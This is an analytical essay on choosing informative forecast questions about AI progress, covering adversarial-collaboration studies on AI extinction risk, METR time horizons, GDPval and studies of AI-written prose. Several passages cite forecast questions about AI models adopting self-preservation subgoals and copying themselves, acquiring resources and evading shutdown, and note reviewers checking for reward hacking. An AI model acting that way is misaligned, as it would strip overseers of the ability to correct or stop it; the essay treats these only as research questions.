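Some direct evidence suggests that popular forecast questions are not necessarily informative. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction, about what could change their minds on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecast questions. A small group of superforecasters then rated how informative 13 of these were, along with ten popular AI questions, most of them from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews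 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

McCaslin and colleagues explain this by saying that people are drawn more to questions that matter in themselves, such as who will win an election, than to questions that are useful as signs of something else. The websites aren't trying to find informative questions either. The researchers also suspect that their own questions are less fun to forecast because they are often complex or technical. They put some online to find out, and ten are in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

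The nine-fold figure is weakly supported, because only seven or eight people did the rating, and they were predicting how much their own minds would change. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the difference was not statistically significant. How informative a question is also depends on the dispute, so a forecaster can't borrow a list made for a different one. Questions about AI movies and about language models playing chess scored 0.00% of the maximum for extinction risk, but a question about movies could still be quite good for testing whether training spreads to creative work.

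The researchers' method of writing questions is easier to reuse. In one-hour interviews, they asked people to name events that would shift their estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely, given what had already happened in the scenario. Question writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases where the answer would be technically right but misleading. They then adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was nearly certain. The same method could work with a few committed supporters of the widening and stall views, and it would need fewer than 75 questions.

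### When two camps searched for such questions together

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the interview study, had run a more ambitious project in April and May 2023. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with pioneering the method out of frustration with debates in which scholars talked past each other.

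*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week discussion of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The participants were 11 people who were worried about this and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median probability fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Several participants said that events in the news, rather than the arguments, had moved them.

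The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they gave the probability of a yes and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated each person's implied probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

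From these numbers Rosenberg and colleagues computed the *value of information*, the expected information defined above but with base-10 logarithms. In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A yes would raise her estimate to 28% and a no would lower it to 15.7%. On average, the answer would remove about 0.015 bits, or 2%, of her uncertainty. That would have ranked the question among the better ones in the study, so requiring 15% from a single question is demanding.

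The researchers also measured how much each answer should narrow the gap between pairs of people, one from each camp. Four of their results matter for anyone choosing questions about training:

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Worried group's median forecast | Skeptics' median forecast | How useful it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a set level in coding | 65% | 70% | Worth almost nothing to the worried group and nothing to the skeptics |
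| At least four peer-reviewed studies show AI models adopting subgoals, such as self-preservation, that help with almost any goal | 65% | 14% | Worth nothing to the median person in either group |
| AI alone writes at least five published academic review articles and at least five top-ten phone apps | 20% | 5% | Worth nothing to the median person in either group |
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finds that they can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | The best at bringing the two sides together |

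In the self-preservation row, the two groups were 51 points apart on whether the behavior would occur, but neither answer would have changed the median participant's estimate of catastrophe. One participant thought such behavior would not be very difficult to demonstrate. The METR question covers similar ground but sets a much harder test, and it did far better. If an enthusiast gives a bestselling AI novel a 60% chance and a skeptic gives it 10%, we likewise have to ask why they disagree. The enthusiast may just expect better marketing, in which case the novel's success would not be evidence about graders.

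Even the METR question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 22.7 for a typical pair. Most of that narrowing would come from a no, which would make the worried group somewhat less worried. A yes would have widened this pair's gap, because the worried person's estimate would have risen by more than the skeptic's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* offers a reason nobody found anything better. When people disagree a lot, a single question probably can't reduce the disagreement much, because if it could, they would already disagree less. This is because your estimate today must equal the average of what you'd believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely you think each answer is. So if two people agree on how likely a yes is and on what they'd conclude from each answer, they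 must already agree today.

A question therefore works very well when two people disagree sharply about what will happen soon but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues give an imaginary case in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused enormous economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so the outcome in 2030 would nearly settle their disagreement about extinction.

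The dispute over training is closer to this imaginary case than the dispute over extinction is. The widening and stall views concern what happens to expert ratings as companies do more training, and some of that will be visible by the end of 2028, so there is no need to extrapolate from 2030 to 2100. This is a reason to expect better than 5%, though nobody has run the same exercise on the two views.

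Not all the skeptics in this debate think in terms of graders, however. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* points out, in discussing the institute's format, that people often disagree because they see the world differently. Patel, for example, could accept every number in a question about graders and still think the question missed the point, because he doubts whether AI can learn on the job. Similarly, in the institute's study, the questions that would have moved the worried group most were mainly about whether researchers can make AI safe, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harm. Both groups, though, would change their minds if people they already trusted changed theirs.

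With 11 people on each side, much of the ranking could be luck, and for the skeptics most of it probably is. We also don't know whether participants will update in 2030 as they said they would. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had been through such collaborations described a shift in beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

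### Outcomes that fit neither view

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that one of the two views is right. Both could be wrong, and if a question doesn't allow for that, its answer will make one view look better supported than it is.

Progress in coding and writing could slow together if computing becomes too expensive, which is roughly what Ord's estimate about reinforcement learning would imply. The expert win rate for reports would then miss its 45% threshold, and the stall view would seem correct even though unreliable graders had not caused the slowdown.

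Suppose we add a general slowdown as a third possibility and start with 40% on widening, 40% on stall and 20% on the slowdown. Under the slowdown, the probability of a yes is only 0.10. After a no, widening falls to 20%, stall rises to 50% and the slowdown rises to 30%. If we had left out the slowdown and started from equal priors, stall would now be at 71%. To tell a stall from a general slowdown, we need to know how coding performance changed over the same period.

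**Coding stalls first.** AI might stop improving at large software projects while its reports and medical advice keep getting better. Neither view leads us to expect this, since both assume that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to check. The reports question would resolve yes, which would favor the widening view, even though the stall in coding would be strong evidence against that shared assumption. Some apparent stalls would only mean that models had reached the top score on a test, so a forecaster should look at harder tests before drawing a conclusion.

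If the leading companies stopped training their best models for a year, the win rate might miss the threshold under either view. Suppose such a pause has a 20% chance of happening and would make the probability of a yes 0.10 under both views. The probability of a yes on the reports question then falls from 0.70 to 0.58 if the widening view is right, and from 0.25 to 0.22 if the other view is right. The expected information drops from 0.15 bits to 0.10, and a no would lower belief in the widening view to 35% instead of 29%.

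In the 2023 collaboration, the worried participants gave a median forecast of 5%, and the skeptics 3%, for an internationally enforced halt to AI research of at least six months by 2030. Those figures are too low to use here because a company can pause its own training without a treaty, and only a handful of companies matter for most of these questions. The simplest solution is to decide in advance that a long pause cancels the question, and to record the pause as a separate result.

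### The five parts of a question

Every forecast question in the sections that follow has a measure, a baseline, a threshold, a date and a probability for each side. The invented question about reports would look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Expert win rate for AI-written business reports against reports by human professionals, from 200 blind comparisons by experienced editors |
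| Baseline | 35%, measured in November 2026 |
| Threshold | 45% or higher |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Each side's probability of a yes | Widening 0.70, stall 0.25 |

The two views must imply different results on the chosen measure, which is usually expert judgment rather than a grader's score. Each question also needs a baseline, the last value measured before it opens. Without one, a forecaster may be predicting something that has already happened. If there is no earlier measurement, someone has to make one before the question opens.

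The threshold has to be far enough from the baseline that chance is unlikely to decide the answer. With 200 independent comparisons at each date, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two readings by about 5 percentage points. A rise from 35% to 36% could therefore easily be chance, but a rise to 45% is about twice the typical shift. With only 50 comparisons at each date, the typical shift would be nearly 10 points, so 45% would be a poor threshold.

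A question should resolve late enough for the two views to imply different probabilities. One that resolves in December 2027 gives an earlier warning than one that resolves in December 2028, but the probabilities under the two views will usually be closer together.

Few people have published the two probabilities that the last part requires. Each question uses a named person's figure where one exists. The other figures are marked "proposed", and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own and check whether the question is still worth asking.

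## Measuring progress relative to coding

To tell a stall in writing from a general slowdown, forecasters have to compare progress in writing with progress in coding, but the two have no common unit. Progress in writing is measured by the expert win rate, as in OpenAI's GDPval test, while progress in coding is mostly measured by the length of the tasks an AI can finish.

### Percentage points and log-odds

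Progress is easiest to compare when both fields have a win rate. In an invented example, AI's expert win rate over one year rises from 40% to 50% in writing and from 60% to 80% in coding. In percentage points, writing improved half as fast as coding. But a percentage point doesn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. A model at 95% can gain only five more points, however much better it gets.

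Log-odds don't run out in this way. For a win rate p,

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

which is 0 at 50% and has no upper limit.

| | Writing | Coding | Writing ÷ coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 40% to 50% | 60% to 80% | |
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Odds of winning | 0.67 to 1 | 1.5 to 4 | |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The odds for writing grew by a factor of 1.5 and the odds for coding by a factor of 2.67. The gain in log-odds is the natural logarithm of each factor, so on this scale writing improved 41% as fast as coding.

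I wouldn't read much into that 41%, because it depends partly on how noisy the judges are. Suppose a third of the editors' verdicts are effectively coin flips, because the two texts are close or the editors are tired. A true rise from 40% to 50% would then be measured as a rise from 43% to 50%, or only 0.27 in log-odds. Writing would seem to lag further behind coding just because its judges are noisier. Forecasters can use the change in the ratio from one period to the next, as long as the kind of judges and their instructions stay the same.

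### What goes wrong when coding nears 100%

Log-odds have no upper limit, but test scores do, which can distort the ratio. Suppose writing later goes from 50% to 60%, another gain of 0.41, while coding goes from 90% to 94% on a set of automatically tested problems, a gain of 0.55. The ratio jumps to 0.73, and writing appears to be catching up fast.

If 5% of the problems have faulty tests that no correct solution can pass, then coding went from 94.7% to 98.9% on the problems that work. That is a gain of 1.65, which makes the ratio 0.25. The same scores can therefore mean that writing is closing in on coding or falling far behind, depending on whether a few problems are broken.

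Chance also distorts measured gains more when scores are near 100%. On a test with 200 problems, two more successes raise a model's score from 97% to 98%, a gain of 0.42 in log-odds. In writing, a model that wins 40% of 200 comparisons would need 20 more wins to gain about as much.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, was for a long time the standard coding benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The company had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. If a 2028 forecast had measured progress on other tasks relative to SWE-bench Verified, the comparison would have become meaningless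 after a year or so.

A reasonable rule (proposed) is to stop using any coding score once it passes 90%.

### Time horizons

The testing group METR publishes estimates of AI models' *time horizons*. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes, which is usually several times shorter. The measure can keep growing as long as someone supplies harder tasks.

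METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It runs the AI model six times on each task. A program scores the model's attempts, and human reviewers check suspicious ones for reward hacking. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

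That curve is a logistic one, which gives us a bridge to log-odds:

log-odds of success = slope × (log₂ of the horizon − log₂ of the task length)

Each time the horizon doubles, the model's log-odds of success on a task of any fixed length rise by the slope. We can estimate the slope from two horizons of one model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The longer time is 3.4 doublings above the shorter one, and the step from 50% to 80% is 1.39 in log-odds, so the slope is about 0.41. One doubling of the coding horizon was therefore worth about as much as a rise in win rate from 40% to 50%. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.)

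The slope differs from model to model, so it's safer not to convert. A forecaster can instead report writing's gain in log-odds for each doubling of the coding horizon. If writing gains 0.41 in a year in which the horizon doubles 2.8 times, the gain is about 0.15 per doubling, and the forecaster can predict whether that figure will have fallen by 2028.

This comparison only works if each doubling of the time horizon means roughly as much as the next. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI as they got longer. Outside that range, difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,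 though both are tenfold increases. This distorts comparisons with 2023 and 2024 more than comparisons from now on, because the best models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago. Nobody knows yet whether difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks.

### How fast the horizon grows, and how well anyone knows

METR has already replaced its task suite once. METR published both sets of results when it brought in the newer suite in January 2026:

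| | Suite of March 2025 | Suite of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Those long tasks with a measured human time | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
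| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR corrected a modeling mistake in March 2026, so some of its current values differ from these.

Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Older models did worse on the new suite and newer ones did better, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A forecaster therefore needs to take both readings from the same suite.

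Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the attempts at which humans failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

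So forecasters should count doublings and ignore the level. The bigger problem is that the tasks are nearly too easy for the models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR said on Twitter that the estimate is very noisy. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the suite "nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

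At 131 days per doubling, the horizon will double 5.8 times by the end of 2028, or between 4.7 and 7.1 times using the ends of METR's interval. Starting from 16 hours, 5.8 doublings lead to nearly 900 hours, which is about five months of full-time work. Tasks would have to be about that long to measure the horizon then, and METR is unlikely to pay several programmers to spend five months each on the same task. It has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

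METR has started to address the problem with an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, along with some judgment tasks on which the models did poorly, and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

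### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Horizons are measured on unusually tidy tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences from real work that METR had already acknowledged. A program scores every task, so the solution must be in a form a program can read. The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few of the tasks involve a limited resource, and few have serious consequences for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

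Even if he's right about that, the graph can still serve as a yardstick here. The forecasts need a record of coding progress on easily checked tasks, and METR designed its tasks to be easily checked. If the tasks involved more taste and persuasion, they would be a worse comparison for writing.

METR's original 2025 study also found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. This gives some support to the widening view, since it suggests that AI keeps improving at messy work even though it lags behind tidy work. But a program could score even the messiest of those tasks, and the stall view is about work that no program can score. In follow-up research, METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. This finding is more relevant, but it concerns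 the level of performance, while the two views disagree about its growth.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

A company that uses coding agents can measure them on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finished research tasks at the company without human help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are fast gains, equal to 1.05 and 1.28 in log-odds over seven months.

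Success varied greatly by type of work. The last three rows come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |
| Communication | 69% |
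| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |

Agents did better at communication than at building infrastructure, although it's usually easier to tell whether infrastructure works than whether a memo is good. This seems to count against the view that AI does best where a program can check the result. But the communication tasks may have been easier, or the people who received the memos may have held them to a lower standard than a compiler applies to code.

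Differences this large also make the overall trend hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of all others, an increase in monitoring from a fifth of their work to three-fifths would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57%, even if the agents did not improve. A change that big within seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily account for some of the rise.

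### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks real data of this kind discredits the famous charts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

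METR's caveats explain part of that gap. Its human times come from people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but replies that the gap is much more than tenfold.

A constant gap wouldn't affect our comparison. If the horizon on real tasks were always 33 times shorter than the horizon on benchmark tasks, both would double equally often. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

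We can check this roughly by treating OpenAI's two published bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and drawing a straight line through their log-odds.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | about 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

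Progress looks as slow as Naam says when measured at 80% success, but nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark when measured at 50%. The interval for the doubling time on METR's benchmark is 3.5 to 5.3 months. The choice of success level may therefore explain much of the dispute about the growth rate.

I trust the 50% row more. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of the shorter tasks in October, so the 50% point is very close to what the company measured, while the 80% point lies far outside both bands. Broken tasks can also distort the 80% horizon, just as they can distort scores on a coding test near its ceiling. If a fifth of the tasks researchers hand over were impossible, the October 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. That would still be far below the benchmark estimates, so Naam is probably right that benchmarks exaggerate how much AI can do reliably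 at work. The case that real coding progress has nearly stopped is much weaker.

Other evidence from inside a company points to acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to help from AI. A blog post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speedup. METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so its finding could be correct even if Naam is right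 about everyday work.

If coding progress accelerates, writing could appear to stall relative to coding even while improving as fast as before. Suppose writing keeps gaining 0.41 in log-odds a year while the coding horizon starts doubling twice as often. Writing's gain per doubling would fall from 0.15 to 0.07. Any question about relative progress should therefore be paired with one about writing's yearly gain. The results support the stall view only if both measures fall.

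### One main series and one backup

METR's 50% time horizon is the best main series. An outside organization measures it, the tasks are easily checked, and its growth rate has held up in several reanalyses. The 80% horizon is too sensitive to faulty tasks, though it would be closer to what employers need.

The coding baseline should be the best publicly released model that METR has measured on its November 2026 tasks by the time the question opens. The baseline model for writing should date from about the same time, since a company's unreleased models can be well ahead of its public ones. METR sometimes takes months to publish a result and skips some models, so the rules should allow three months after the end of 2028 for a measurement to appear (proposed).

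If METR changes its tasks again, it will have to measure some of the same models on both suites, as it did with 14 models in January. A forecaster can then count the doublings on the old suite up to a shared model and add the doublings on the new suite from that model onward. If the best model of 2028 is too capable for the suite to measure fully, METR may be able to give only a minimum. If that minimum shows that coding doubled at least five times, writing's gain per doubling is at most its total gain divided by five. That limit could be enough to resolve a question about whether writing fell behind as yes, but not as no.

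Suppose writing starts at a 40% win rate and keeps gaining 0.15 per doubling. By the end of 2028 it would reach about 61% with 5.8 doublings, 57% with 4.7, and about 65% with 7.1. The large uncertainty about METR's doubling time therefore changes the win rate that writing has to reach by only about four points either way, less than the chance error in many expert surveys.

The backup is OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, which was 35% in October 2026. It covers real work and doesn't depend on METR. But OpenAI controls it completely and, according to Naam, has already changed its method once this year. Both readings should therefore use the same method and, if OpenAI publishes enough detail, the same mix of tasks. At the pace of the past seven months, the rate would reach about 88% by the end of 2027 and 98% a year later. It can replace METR's series in the 2027 questions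 if needed, but in 2028 it will probably be useful only if progress has slowed or OpenAI has added longer tasks.

METR has also proposed a measure with no pass mark, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes the first trial in July 2026, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public competition among volunteers. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure is attractive for 2028 because it has no fixed set of problems to run out of, but this version would not make a good backup. The volunteers post their improvements online, so a model trained in 2028 may already have read answers that the July 2026 models had to find themselves.

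## Forecasts for professional writing

A forecast question about writing needs a baseline before anyone can set its threshold. As a possible source, GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on office work, is large and has working professionals as judges, but most of its tasks are not mainly about prose. The studies that isolate prose are small and mostly use old models.

### What GDPval measures

To build the GDPval test, OpenAI took nine large sectors of the American economy and chose the mostly computer-based occupations in each that pay the most in total wages, 44 in all (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional. One task, shown on a 2026 conference poster about GDPval, is to make an illustrated guide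 to taking reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii.

The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. A judge from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the AI's work against the professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes nearly two hours on average. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people judge each attempt, so a model's score comes from about 1,980 comparisons.

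| Published | Model | Wins or ties against professionals | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Experts |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | Experts |
| 2026 (poster) | Best model at the time | Roughly 74% | Experts |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not stated |

The second row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, which credits the figure to expert human judges. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company's source for the last figure, doesn't state who judged the work. A cautious forecaster would therefore treat 71% to 74% as the latest expert results.

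Three months later, OpenAI's launch announcement no longer included a comparison with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives scores on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, these scores are Elo ratings, like those used to rank chess players, and are computed from blind comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was 254 points above GPT-5.5's, so by the standard Elo formula it should win about 81% of comparisons between the two. That is a big improvement, but it can't be converted into a win rate against professionals because they aren't rated on the same scale. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes, so the April figure is now several models old.

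GDPval also counts a tie as a full win, while an expert win rate counts it as half a win. If GPT-5.5 won 60% of its comparisons and tied 24.9%, its GDPval score would be about 85% and its expert win rate about 72%.

### How little of it is about writing

Some of the rise since 2025 may come from better formatting rather than better prose. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A lawyer might well prefer a memo without the squares even if its argument were no better.

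Three of the 44 occupations (editors, journalists and lawyers) consist largely of writing, and together they have 15 of the 220 public tasks. A win rate from those 15 tasks would have a typical chance error between about 4 percentage points, if the nine verdicts on each task were completely independent, and about 13 points, if they always agreed. That makes the public tasks too few for a forecast about writing. The full set has at least 30 tasks for each occupation, so OpenAI could publish a much better baseline by having experts judge the 90 or more tasks from these three.

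Win rates by file type give a rough idea of how writing might differ from other work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists win rates for plain text in the first results of only 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for GPT-5. Claude's rate was 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint presentations. So the models did worst in the format where only the words can be judged. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so those tasks may have been harder. These figures also predate the big jump in the overall score.

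The tasks are also unusually tidy. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* notes that each one is self-contained and doesn't require the AI to deal with a messy working environment. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut its requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. Editors and lawyers often get requests without such hints.

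### How well the automatic grader agreed with experts

Expert judging is expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. To compare its verdicts with those of human experts, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the judge preferred the AI's work, 0 if the judge preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and human experts, and 70.8% between human experts.

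Random guessing would agree with the experts about 50% of the time, so the grader's agreement with the experts exceeded chance by about three-quarters as much as the experts' agreement with one another did. That is encouraging for the widening view, but average agreement overstates a grader's ability when many of the products come from weak models. If a model loses 87% of its comparisons, a grader that always picks the human will agree with the experts 87% of the time without reading anything. More of the comparisons become close as models improve, and agreement was lower for the more capable models, both between the grader and the experts and among the experts themselves.

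The grader also did worse on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models tend to favor their own output. GDPval's grader would therefore be least reliable on the models that matter most for a forecast resolving in 2028, and OpenAI still recommends using human experts to grade.

### When trained writers judge the prose

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) is the most useful study of prose on its own. It involved 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing. Each writer imitated well-known authors, such as Marilynne Robinson or Kazuo Ishiguro, in passages of 200 to 450 words, using 20 samples of the author's prose and a description of the passage's content. Three AI models got the same instructions. The writers then judged pairs of passages that did not include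 their own, without knowing whether a machine had written either one. Another 131 people, college-educated but not trained as writers, judged the same pairs.

The researchers also tried *fine-tuning*, or further training on a chosen set of texts. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors.

| Share of pairs in which judges preferred the AI's writing | Trained writers | Other readers |
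|---|---|---|
| Models with instructions and samples only | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning on the author's books | 62.2% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning raised the log-odds by about 2.1 among the trained writers, five times as much as a rise from 40% to 50%. The researchers suggest that it removed the clichés and ornate phrases by which experts had recognized AI prose. The result is evidence that language models can write well, but it doesn't support the widening view, because these copies were trained to imitate published books, without a model grader.

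These percentages can't serve as a baseline for 2026, because the models date from 2024 and all the human writers were imitating someone else's voice. The passages are also too short to test whether a writer can organize an argument. There were only 90 pairs after fine-tuning, so the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 72%.

Three expert judges compared each pair, and the majority decided. A majority vote exaggerates one-sided results. If the judges voted independently, 17.3% of majority decisions would correspond to about 26% of individual votes. Forecasters should use individual votes, because a change from one judge to three could otherwise look like a change in AI. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes what looks like the same contest, with 28 writers and 50 authors, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

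Newer evidence about nonfiction is patchier. In *LLM or Human?*, a 2026 study of research abstracts, 45% of participants preferred abstracts written by a person and edited by an AI, while 27% to 28% preferred those written entirely by people, and a similar share preferred those written entirely by AI. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who revised abstracts rated the AI-written ones as more readable (73 points versus 68) and generally changed them less. Researchers with doctorates, however, made substantially more changes to the AI's text.

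The Epoch AI writer who forecast when AI would write a usable article also had Claude Opus 4.5 attempt one in February 2026. The model received examples of the newsletter's style and the data for a piece about AI forecasts. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. After about forty comments over two rounds, the prose was still stilted and often inaccurate, and the writer would rather have started again. But he thought that data analysis, graphs and not knowing his preferences had held Claude back more than the writing had. A forecast about writing should therefore specify that the model gets the facts and the house style, or it may measure something other than writing ability.

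### Why readers can be happier while editors are not

The gap in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's table exists partly because the two groups looked for different things. Untrained readers praised passages that flowed and were easy to follow. One reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for them. Trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice and the characters' inner lives, and they marked a passage down for explaining what the dialogue already made clear.

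Training could then please one group and not the other. In an invented example, every text is scored out of 10 for smoothness and for distinctiveness. General readers base 90% of their opinion on smoothness and 10% on distinctiveness, while editors base 40% on smoothness and 60% on distinctiveness.

| Version of the model | Smoothness | Distinctiveness | General readers | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
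| First | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 5.2 |

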